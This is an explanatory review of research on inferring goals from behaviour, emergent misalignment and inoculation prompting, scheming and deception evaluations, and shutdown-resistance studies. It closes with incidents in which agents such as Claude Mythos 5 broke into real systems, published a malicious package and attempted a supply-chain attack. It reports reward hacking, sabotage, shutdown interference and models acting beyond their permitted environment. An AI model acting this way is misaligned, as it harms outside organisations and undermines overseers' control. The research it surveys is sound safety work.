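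A slightly wrong belief about chance has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst thinks an action is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Under that belief, a person who gets 1 point either way has the same expected reward as one who gains 101 points if it turns out well and loses 99 if it doesn't. If the chance of a good outcome is actually 49%, the first person still expects 1 point, but the second expects to lose 1 (0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99) and should avoid an action the analyst thinks is worth taking.

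Errors in measuring the behavior can matter just as much. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but telling them apart would take a very long record of choices. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, even a tiny error in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward that is almost the reverse of the true one. Excluding people who are nearly indifferent doesn't remove the problem, because stronger rewards can also assign similar numbers and still rank policies very differently.

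These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Few people would gain 990 points from opening reviews and lose 1,000 from leaving them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the analysis to realistic goals could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true goal is still included. Their theorems show that a nearly correct model of a person offers no general protection, but not how often inference goes badly wrong.

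Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that simulated many of the biases known from psychology. Wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of the person from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

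The article also mentions work by Freedman and colleagues on choice sets, the options that a person is choosing from. Assuming the wrong choice set can make the inferred reward catastrophically wrong. This error is easy to make with a click log. If the page code lists 40 washers but the shopper saw only the first six, a labeller may conclude that she rejected 34 products she never saw.

### Learning what players believe

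In an experiment with real people, Reddy and colleagues reduced one kind of misspecification, false beliefs about how actions work, by estimating what Lunar Lander players believed about the controls. They avoided part of the ambiguity by first watching people do tasks whose goal was already known. When the goal is fixed, the remaining errors give some evidence about the player's beliefs.

Knowing one goal isn't enough to infer a player's beliefs. If the player always has the same target, the belief that every button leads straight to it explains anything the player does, just as a reward of zero is consistent with any behavior. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. In a simulated grid world, their estimates of the player's beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and more accurate still when the method assumed that these beliefs were fairly close to the truth,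 provided that they were. A competing method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

In Lunar Lander, the known goals were nine landing sites. Players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

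The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly when the system used these inferred beliefs to correct their controls. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also went from 18 to 84 actions per minute, which let them steady the lander with quick bursts of its engines.

The experiment is good evidence that modeling false beliefs can make an assistant more useful, but weaker evidence that the method found the players' actual beliefs. Reddy and colleagues had no independent measure of these beliefs. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier to fly whatever the player believes. The players' goals are more certain than their beliefs because the researchers assigned the goals, which nobody does for an ordinary shopper, and the players strongly agreed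 that they understood the task (6.42 out of 7, even without help).

### Credit for the wrong feature

A method can also have a good model of the person and still misidentify what she wants. Suppose that every washer under $150 also has free shipping, and that a shopper always picks one of these. Her choices fit wanting to save money on the product and wanting to avoid shipping fees equally well. If the learned reward favors free shipping when she cares about the price, the method has mistaken something that accompanies her goal for the goal itself, which researchers call causal confusion.

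Testing the reward on more sessions from the same site wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reward would predict her choices perfectly. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but that accurate predictions are much weaker evidence that it has correctly inferred something unobserved, such as a preference.

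The mistake appears when an assistant acts on the reward, because it may look for washers outside the range that she chose from. It might buy a $400 washer that ships free. Searching for high rewards is likely to lead it to cases where free shipping doesn't mean a low price. An experimenter could find the error sooner by offering her a cheap washer with a shipping fee and an expensive one without, so more behavior does help here if it comes from situations that separate price from shipping.

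Steinhardt and Evans also discuss the problem of short-term data. A shopper who compares washers today and plans to order one on payday looks uninterested in buying one if the record ends today. Her whole policy would include the order, but researchers never observe a person's whole policy.

### What the evaluator thought she saw

Many developers train models on human ratings, which may also rest on false beliefs about what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A method that assumed the raters saw the hand's position correctly would infer that they wanted it in front of the ball.

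Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the rater believed had happened. In their model, a rater cares about certain features of what the system does, and the value of each result is a weighted sum:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight),

feedback = sum over features of (strength the rater perceives × weight).

The weights represent what the rater wants. If we know what she perceived in enough different examples and how she rated them, we can solve for the weights with school algebra. In one invented example, a child, Alice, rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Given how much of four features she perceives in each story, the only weights that fit her ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral instruction. This means she likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons.

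The method can also show what the feedback does not determine. In another example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. Her ratings don't reflect her opinion of vulnerabilities, so they are consistent with a goal that gives vulnerabilities any weight, including a positive one. An AI system trained on a goal with a positive weight would earn a reward for writing insecure code.

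An analyst who wrongly assumed that she had noticed the flaw would calculate a weight of zero for vulnerabilities and conclude that she didn't care about security, because she rated the code no lower than equally good code that was secure. If the analyst knew she had overlooked the flaw, the rating would leave the weight unknown. Lang and Forré show that adding one example with a vulnerability she does notice is enough to determine the weight, even though she still misjudges the earlier example.

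The algebra depends on knowing what the rater perceived, and nobody has a complete list of the features that a real person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. They require only a model of the rater's beliefs that is flexible enough to represent the true one, as long as the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. The first condition makes the second harder to meet, because a more flexible model usually leaves more possibilities open. The paper is theoretical and its examples are small and invented, so it shows that the approach could work in principle but not how well it would work with real raters.

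### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

Lang and Forré suggest building such belief models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Researchers have found that simple linear calculations can translate some of language models' internal activity into concepts that people recognize. If the rater's concepts are among these, a foundation model might represent her beliefs without anyone listing them.

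A language model has learned from countless accounts of why people do things, so it starts with many of the assumptions that people share about each other's goals. It can judge it unlikely that someone who picks coffee over ditch water prefers the ditch water and reliably errs, but quite possible that a smoker who says she wants to quit prefers not to smoke and reliably errs. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this kind of information has to come from outside the record of behavior.

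The theorem still holds even if the model seems to have learned these assumptions from data. The model's training text includes people's statements about their own goals and those of others, but taking these statements as evidence of what people want already assumes something about how words relate to wishes. That assumption is usually a good one, though the words themselves can't prove it.

To infer a goal from behavior, a model has to add an assumption about the person, which is a form of projection. The assumption can supply information that the behavior lacks, but it can also lead to the wrong goal if it doesn't fit the person. It will fit most people in familiar situations, so inferred goals often look reasonable. It is least dependable for people with unusual goals or beliefs, whose behavior may be hard to tell apart from everyone else's.

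Some recent results suggest how much models depend on assumptions about what people usually want. Models often failed on Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems, where the goals were random and these assumptions could not help. In the phone-use study, Act2Intention, a model's labels were much closer to users' own statements after it was fine-tuned on such statements. Part of this gain probably came from learning the users' wording, but the original model's general knowledge of people was clearly not enough to reproduce what these users had said.

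Researchers can at least make a labelling method's assumptions explicit. If the method uses Bayes' rule, they can change the assumptions about how common each goal is and how people with that goal act, and see whether the inferred goal changes too. If a shopper's inferred goal stays the same under every reasonable assumption, the label is based mainly on her behavior. If it reverses, as it did in the example of the closed browser window, the label mainly reflects what the labeller believes about shoppers.

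Belief models built from language models need a similar check. A capable model might detect the vulnerability in the code and wrongly infer that the reviewer had noticed it too. It would then interpret her favorable rating as a sign that she didn't mind the vulnerability. This error would become more common as the model detected more flaws that she couldn't see. Asking her which problems she had noticed would expose it.

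## How does a purpose attached to training data change what a model learns?

Researchers have trained language models on insecure code, and what the models learned depended on why the user in the training examples seemed to want the code. A safety classifier that misidentifies a user's purpose makes one wrong decision at a time, but a wrong purpose in training data could change how a model behaves in situations the data never covered.

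### One set of code, two requests

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other language models on conversations in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability. The user hasn't asked for the vulnerability, and the assistant doesn't mention it. After this training, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behavior to many others "emergent misalignment".

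Researchers measure misalignment by repeatedly asking a model open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and having another model judge the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerabilities for a legitimate reason, such as showing them to students in a secure programming course. Neither set produced broad misalignment. The researchers hypothesized that the teaching request explains the code without malice by the assistant.

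The comparison shows that a model can learn different things from the same code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the purpose. A user who asks for vulnerable code also knows that it is vulnerable, so the assistant is following an instruction and isn't deceiving anyone. Training on requests for insecure code that gave no reason, or a bad one, would help separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of being asked.

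### Requesting the unwanted behavior

In October 2025, two teams introduced inoculation prompting, a training method that also works by changing the request. The trainer adds to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches a model to use both everywhere. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

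They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task), and a set containing only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction almost eliminated broad misalignment in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code for users did not.

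The teaching request gives the insecure code an innocent purpose and the inoculation prompt gives it a malicious one, yet both limit the spread. The benefit therefore can't depend on the purpose being good. The two are alike in making the behavior unsurprising.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, tested the method on reward hacking, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs than when they didn't. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training.

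But small differences in wording affected how well inoculation worked. In the experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behavior.

### An excuse for reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of inoculation in more realistic conditions, using models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post that summarizes the study, lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors among the results. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, and Anthropic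 began using the method to train Claude. Ordinary safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

In one variant of the study, the researchers took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes. This didn't prevent misalignment, particularly in the agent tests. The variant is especially relevant to inferred labels because the permission, like an inferred reason, was added after the action. The timing may not be the cause, since the variant also replaced reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation added to old data will protect a model as well as one that was there from the start.

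Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, worked with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Average misalignment was highest with the instruction "please hack". But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made these results hard to interpret.

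In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce the benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those with a prompt calling reward hacking "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

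Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model the excuse before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then defended this opinion, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had never read the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Learning to repeat the excuse evidently did not give the model the protection that the same excuse provides in a prompt.

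### Why the context matters

According to Tan and colleagues, inoculation works because it leaves the model with less to learn. Fine-tuning changes a model most where it gave the training text a low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 50% after an instruction to be malicious. The loss on that answer, measured as −log₂ of the probability, falls from 6.6 bits to 1 bit. Fine-tuning then puts much less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

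To test this, they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although a similar experiment with a character who writes in capitals was less successful. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually inoculated better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Qwen 2 was an exception, because the instructions inoculated it even though none of them made it cheat before training. An instruction may raise the probability of cheating by too little to show up in a test.

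Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though much less than harmful data, as one would expect if models were forgetting how to behave. Forgetting may well contribute, but it doesn't easily explain why the same insecure code causes so much less misalignment when the user asks for it for teaching purposes.

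Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) give a newer account, based on the model's beliefs, in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Among models trained on mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still favored the right ones in multiple-choice questions. *Knowingly Wrong* suggests that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

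Another experiment used two datasets to teach the model false versions of 12 recent events. One dataset only asserted the false outcome of each event, while the other described a coherent world in which it had happened. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and it left the model with less belief in the truth. The datasets also differed in wording, so belief may not fully explain the difference in misalignment.

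If this account is right, a false reason could do harm simply because it conflicts with information the model has. However, the experiments used facts the model had already learned, and a model has little information to contradict "I couldn't find a washer I liked" as one stranger's motive. Applying the result to inferred intentions is an extrapolation that seems most plausible for labels that contradict something visible in the record.

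### When the purpose comes back

If training ties a behavior to a stated purpose, the behavior may return when a prompt mentions that purpose. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code requested for teaching. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only". Copies trained on secure code stayed close to zero with the same note. The effect nearly disappeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

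Some prompts also brought out the unwanted behavior in inoculated models. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Putting the same instruction in the prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model identify as Hitler again.

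The triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behavior when they produce internal activity similar to the training instruction's. This similarity predicted the effect better than the text of the prompts alone. Using an invented word instead of ordinary English doesn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), English synonyms for the invented word, or a prompt that negated it, often still produced misaligned behavior.

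Written reasons seem to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly, paired with another model's deliberately wrong answers. When they repeated the instruction after training, 18.4% of DeepSeek's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the other model had reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% if they deleted the reasoning before training and 3.1% if they kept it. They interpret the reasoning, which might include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, as a longer form of inoculation.

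Most of that improvement came without the model seeing any reasons, so the content of the reasons can account for only a small part of it. The model that gave the answers also wrote the reasons before answering, so they are closer to first-party labels than to guesses that someone adds later.

### A benign label on harmful data

Suppose a recording shows an employee copying customer records to a private account, and a labeller who doesn't suspect theft writes "I'm backing up my work". The experiments suggest two dangers. The model might learn to copy records whenever someone mentions a backup, just as GPT-4.1 misbehaved when someone mentioned a class. Or it might learn that copying records is ordinary behavior that needs no special reason.

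Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested something close to the second danger. Their training data mixed wanted and unwanted traits, such as practical help with medical decisions alongside dangerous medical advice. They inoculated most examples by pairing them with an instruction that requested the unwanted trait. They paired a small set of clean examples with ordinary prompts, some of which explicitly ruled that trait out. In six experiments, this reduced the unwanted trait more than inoculating every example did.

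They then deliberately introduced sorting errors. The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared when nobody requested it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each percentage is a share of the group that contains the errors.

| Share of examples in the wrong group | Unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts | Clean behavior under prompts requesting the unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.4 |
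| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Treating bad examples as clean did far more damage than the opposite error. The 5% error rate involved only about a dozen different examples, repeated to fill 60 of about 5,000 places in the training data. A team using this method should therefore treat doubtful examples as bad.

The experiment is good evidence that harmful data is dangerous when it looks normal, but its prompts were requests, not guesses about motives, so it doesn't show what happens when a labeller invents an innocent reason. An invented reason might confine the behavior, as the teaching requests mostly did, or it might offer no protection, as in Anthropic's rewritten episodes.

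Attaching an innocent reason to harmful data could also help it pass a filter. This is another extrapolation, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results show that filters depend heavily on explicit signs of harm. Two filters flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice, but at most 2.2% of any dataset of false events, although some of those datasets caused misalignment.

### A hostile label on harmless data

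Suppose an accountant deletes duplicate invoices, and a labeller writes "I need to get rid of these before the auditors see them". When hostile text like this is part of the prompt, existing experiments give little support to the fear that a model will learn dishonesty from it. In the table's last column, training on clean answers under a prompt requesting bad behavior did no harm on average. Wichers and colleagues also added inoculation prompts to clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with odd musical tastes, calling the assistant malicious made the model less misaligned.

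These results may not apply to rationales. The model reads an inoculation prompt, which the trainer later removes. In datasets such as AgentNet, the model learns to write the rationale itself, in the first person, before it acts. Training on the invoice label would directly teach the model to produce a dishonest thought, and no one could later remove that thought by editing the prompt, because the model would generate it.

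In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful answers in a prompt led to more broad misalignment when the prompt presented them as behavior to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. The paper studied prompts, not training, but it suggests that this difference matters. A rationale that a model learns to write is more like behavior to continue than evidence to consult.

None of these experiments trained a model to write false hostile motives for harmless actions, so the claim that this would teach a hostile character is still an extrapolation. A direct test would pair the same harmless recordings with accurate, innocent and hostile reasons, once as text the model reads and once as text it has to write. It would then ask each model questions unrelated to the recordings.

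## What goes wrong when AI systems are judged by the goals attributed to them?

A labeller can misread an AI system's intentions as easily as an accountant's. Evaluators study what a model did and conclude that it was scheming, protecting itself or honestly confused, and developers may use that conclusion to decide whether to release or retrain it. Unlike researchers who study shoppers, evaluators can change one detail and run the same episode again. In 2026, such reruns helped overturn an explanation Anthropic had published two months earlier.

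### The case for looking for goals

Two coding agents could pass every test a developer sets, even if one is trying to write programs that work and the other is trying to pass tests. They would behave identically until a test was faulty, when the first would report the fault and the second would exploit it. The developer couldn't tell them apart by their past successes, but could by knowing their goals.

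Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the general case for describing systems as if they had beliefs. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. The paper calculates the limits of such predictions for an AI system in a new situation. It assumes that the agent always takes the action with the best expected result and has correct beliefs about what its actions do in training. It also assumes that observers know what counts as a good result, but not what the agent believes would happen under other conditions.

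In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level A. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to level A.

The training record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at level A. If the AI believes they would all respond to treatment 1 and none to treatment 0, it expects success rates of 100% and 20%. If it believes the opposite, it expects 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

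In a case like this, an observer can rule out an action *d*\* only if some other action *d* satisfies

*P*(success at level A with *d*) − [*P*(success at level A with *d*\*) + 1 − *P*(level A)] > 0,

where each *P* is a share of all training patients. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, this gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If 90% of training patients had been at level A, with the same success rates there, the result would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could. Behavior is therefore a better guide when the new situation was already common in training.

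Observing an agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how, an observer can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also considers whether an AI intends to be fair, meaning that it would expect the same result for a person if they belonged to a different group. Any behavior is compatible with that intention, so observers can never prove that the AI intends to be unfair, and they can't prove that it is close to fair either.

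These limits apply even when the observer knows the AI's goal. In practice the goal is uncertain too, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. But the bounds allow for every belief consistent with the record, however strange. A developer can also often test the system in the new situation before relying on it.

### Cheese, food or hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that it behaves as one would expect of something pursuing that goal. A mouse that walks steadily toward a piece of cheese scores higher than one that wanders. But if there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. Even a mouse that walks steadily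 toward the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger.

Researchers can train a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activity, but they first have to choose examples of it, so the result still depends on their judgment of what counts as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

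This is a good reason to distrust a bare statement that a model wants to protect its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is a weaker objection to using goals for prediction. "Wants cheese" and "wants food" lead to different predictions about whether a mouse will eat bread, and an experimenter can test them by offering it some. Some differences in goals never lead to different behavior, but many that matter for safety do.

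### Lessons from ape language

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted all the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and asked whether the chimpanzees were just signing until they got a treat.

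Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the evidence for scheming. GPT-4 is often said to have deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In another study, models told to give wrong answers gave them, which shows that they follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a move can also be unexpected because it is bad.

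Summerfield and colleagues also propose a useful comparison with a model that is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down faces the same kind of conflict in a more menacing scenario. If models waver equally often in both cases, their behavior is poor evidence of a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing the two, so their alternative explanation also needs testing.

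They also object to words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper on models that feign compliance. This objection matters less for safety, because a model that covertly disables its monitoring is dangerous whatever we call its mental state. They say they want better methods because the risk is serious.

### Labels for deception detectors

A deception detector is meant to recognize when an AI system is trying to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have enough of these examples, because the label depends on what the model believed and wanted.

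A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have meant to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities but penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned to conceal something or was acting on a reflex that training produced.

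Role-play makes it harder to label a model's answers as honest or dishonest. In an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers, so it may have treated the scene as fiction.

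A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to dissuade. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, it almost always returned to its usual identity when given permission to stop role-playing. A false statement that Gemini makes after being told it is Qwen may therefore be an honest mistake.

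Researchers could instead label an answer deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models of 2025. But it labels all unstated deception honest, so a detector that recognized only stated plans to deceive would get a perfect score. Detectors' measured accuracy may therefore not apply to the cases that worry people most, though none of this shows that the detectors fail.

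### Survival or an unfinished task

The dispute over shutdown began with an experiment by Palisade Research, in which models worked through simple problems and used a command to get each new question. Partway through, they learned that using the command again would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

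These models may have resisted shutdown because they wanted to survive, or because they had two instructions and took finishing the task to be the more important one. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguishes between these explanations by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that allowing shutdown takes priority. A model with a strong wish to survive should keep resisting after that clarification, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped. Its written reasoning before the clarification had also been about completing the task.

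The test is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that model, but it doesn't exclude a weak one that clear instructions override. It also doesn't show that ambiguity was the only cause. On almost any task, a model can reason that it won't finish if it is switched off. Palisade's title also cites incomplete tasks as a cause, so the two teams' explanations are closer than the dispute suggests.

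In Palisade's trials, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is easier to explain by how models weigh instructions than by a fear of being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

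Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that those models existed. The researchers suggested that the cause was an aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The article also suggests that models may copy protective behavior from human writing. A useful control would be to ask the same models to delete something else of value, such as the only copy of a family's photographs.

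### Anthropic's revised explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's explanation in July was that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation.

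In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

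To check that statement, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and hadn't read that the exercise was offline. Under Bayes' rule, a model that has read this should need stronger evidence to conclude that a system is real.

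The reruns are more convincing because they changed less at once. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real at a point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to proceed, weakening that belief should have changed that rate more.

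The model also responded to evidence that it was acting on real systems. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, a kind of momentum that requires neither a wish to do harm nor secret knowledge.

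Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness. "Recklessness" is fairly close to the recorded conduct, but "biased reasoning" is still an inference about how the model reached its conclusions. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it couldn't identify a single root cause in training.

Another model behaved similarly, apparently for a different reason. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. This model was much less likely to continue when there were clues that the attack was unauthorized. The difference is a practical reason to investigate motives, because a clearer statement of permission might have prevented one incident but not the other.

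Anthropic also rebuilt elements of the incidents in a simulation and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. These two models may be more careful, or they may be better at recognizing tests. The results don't show which, and only greater care would make the models safer outside a test.

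### The UK institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target through software it relies on. The model created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to influence the maintainer of an open-source project.

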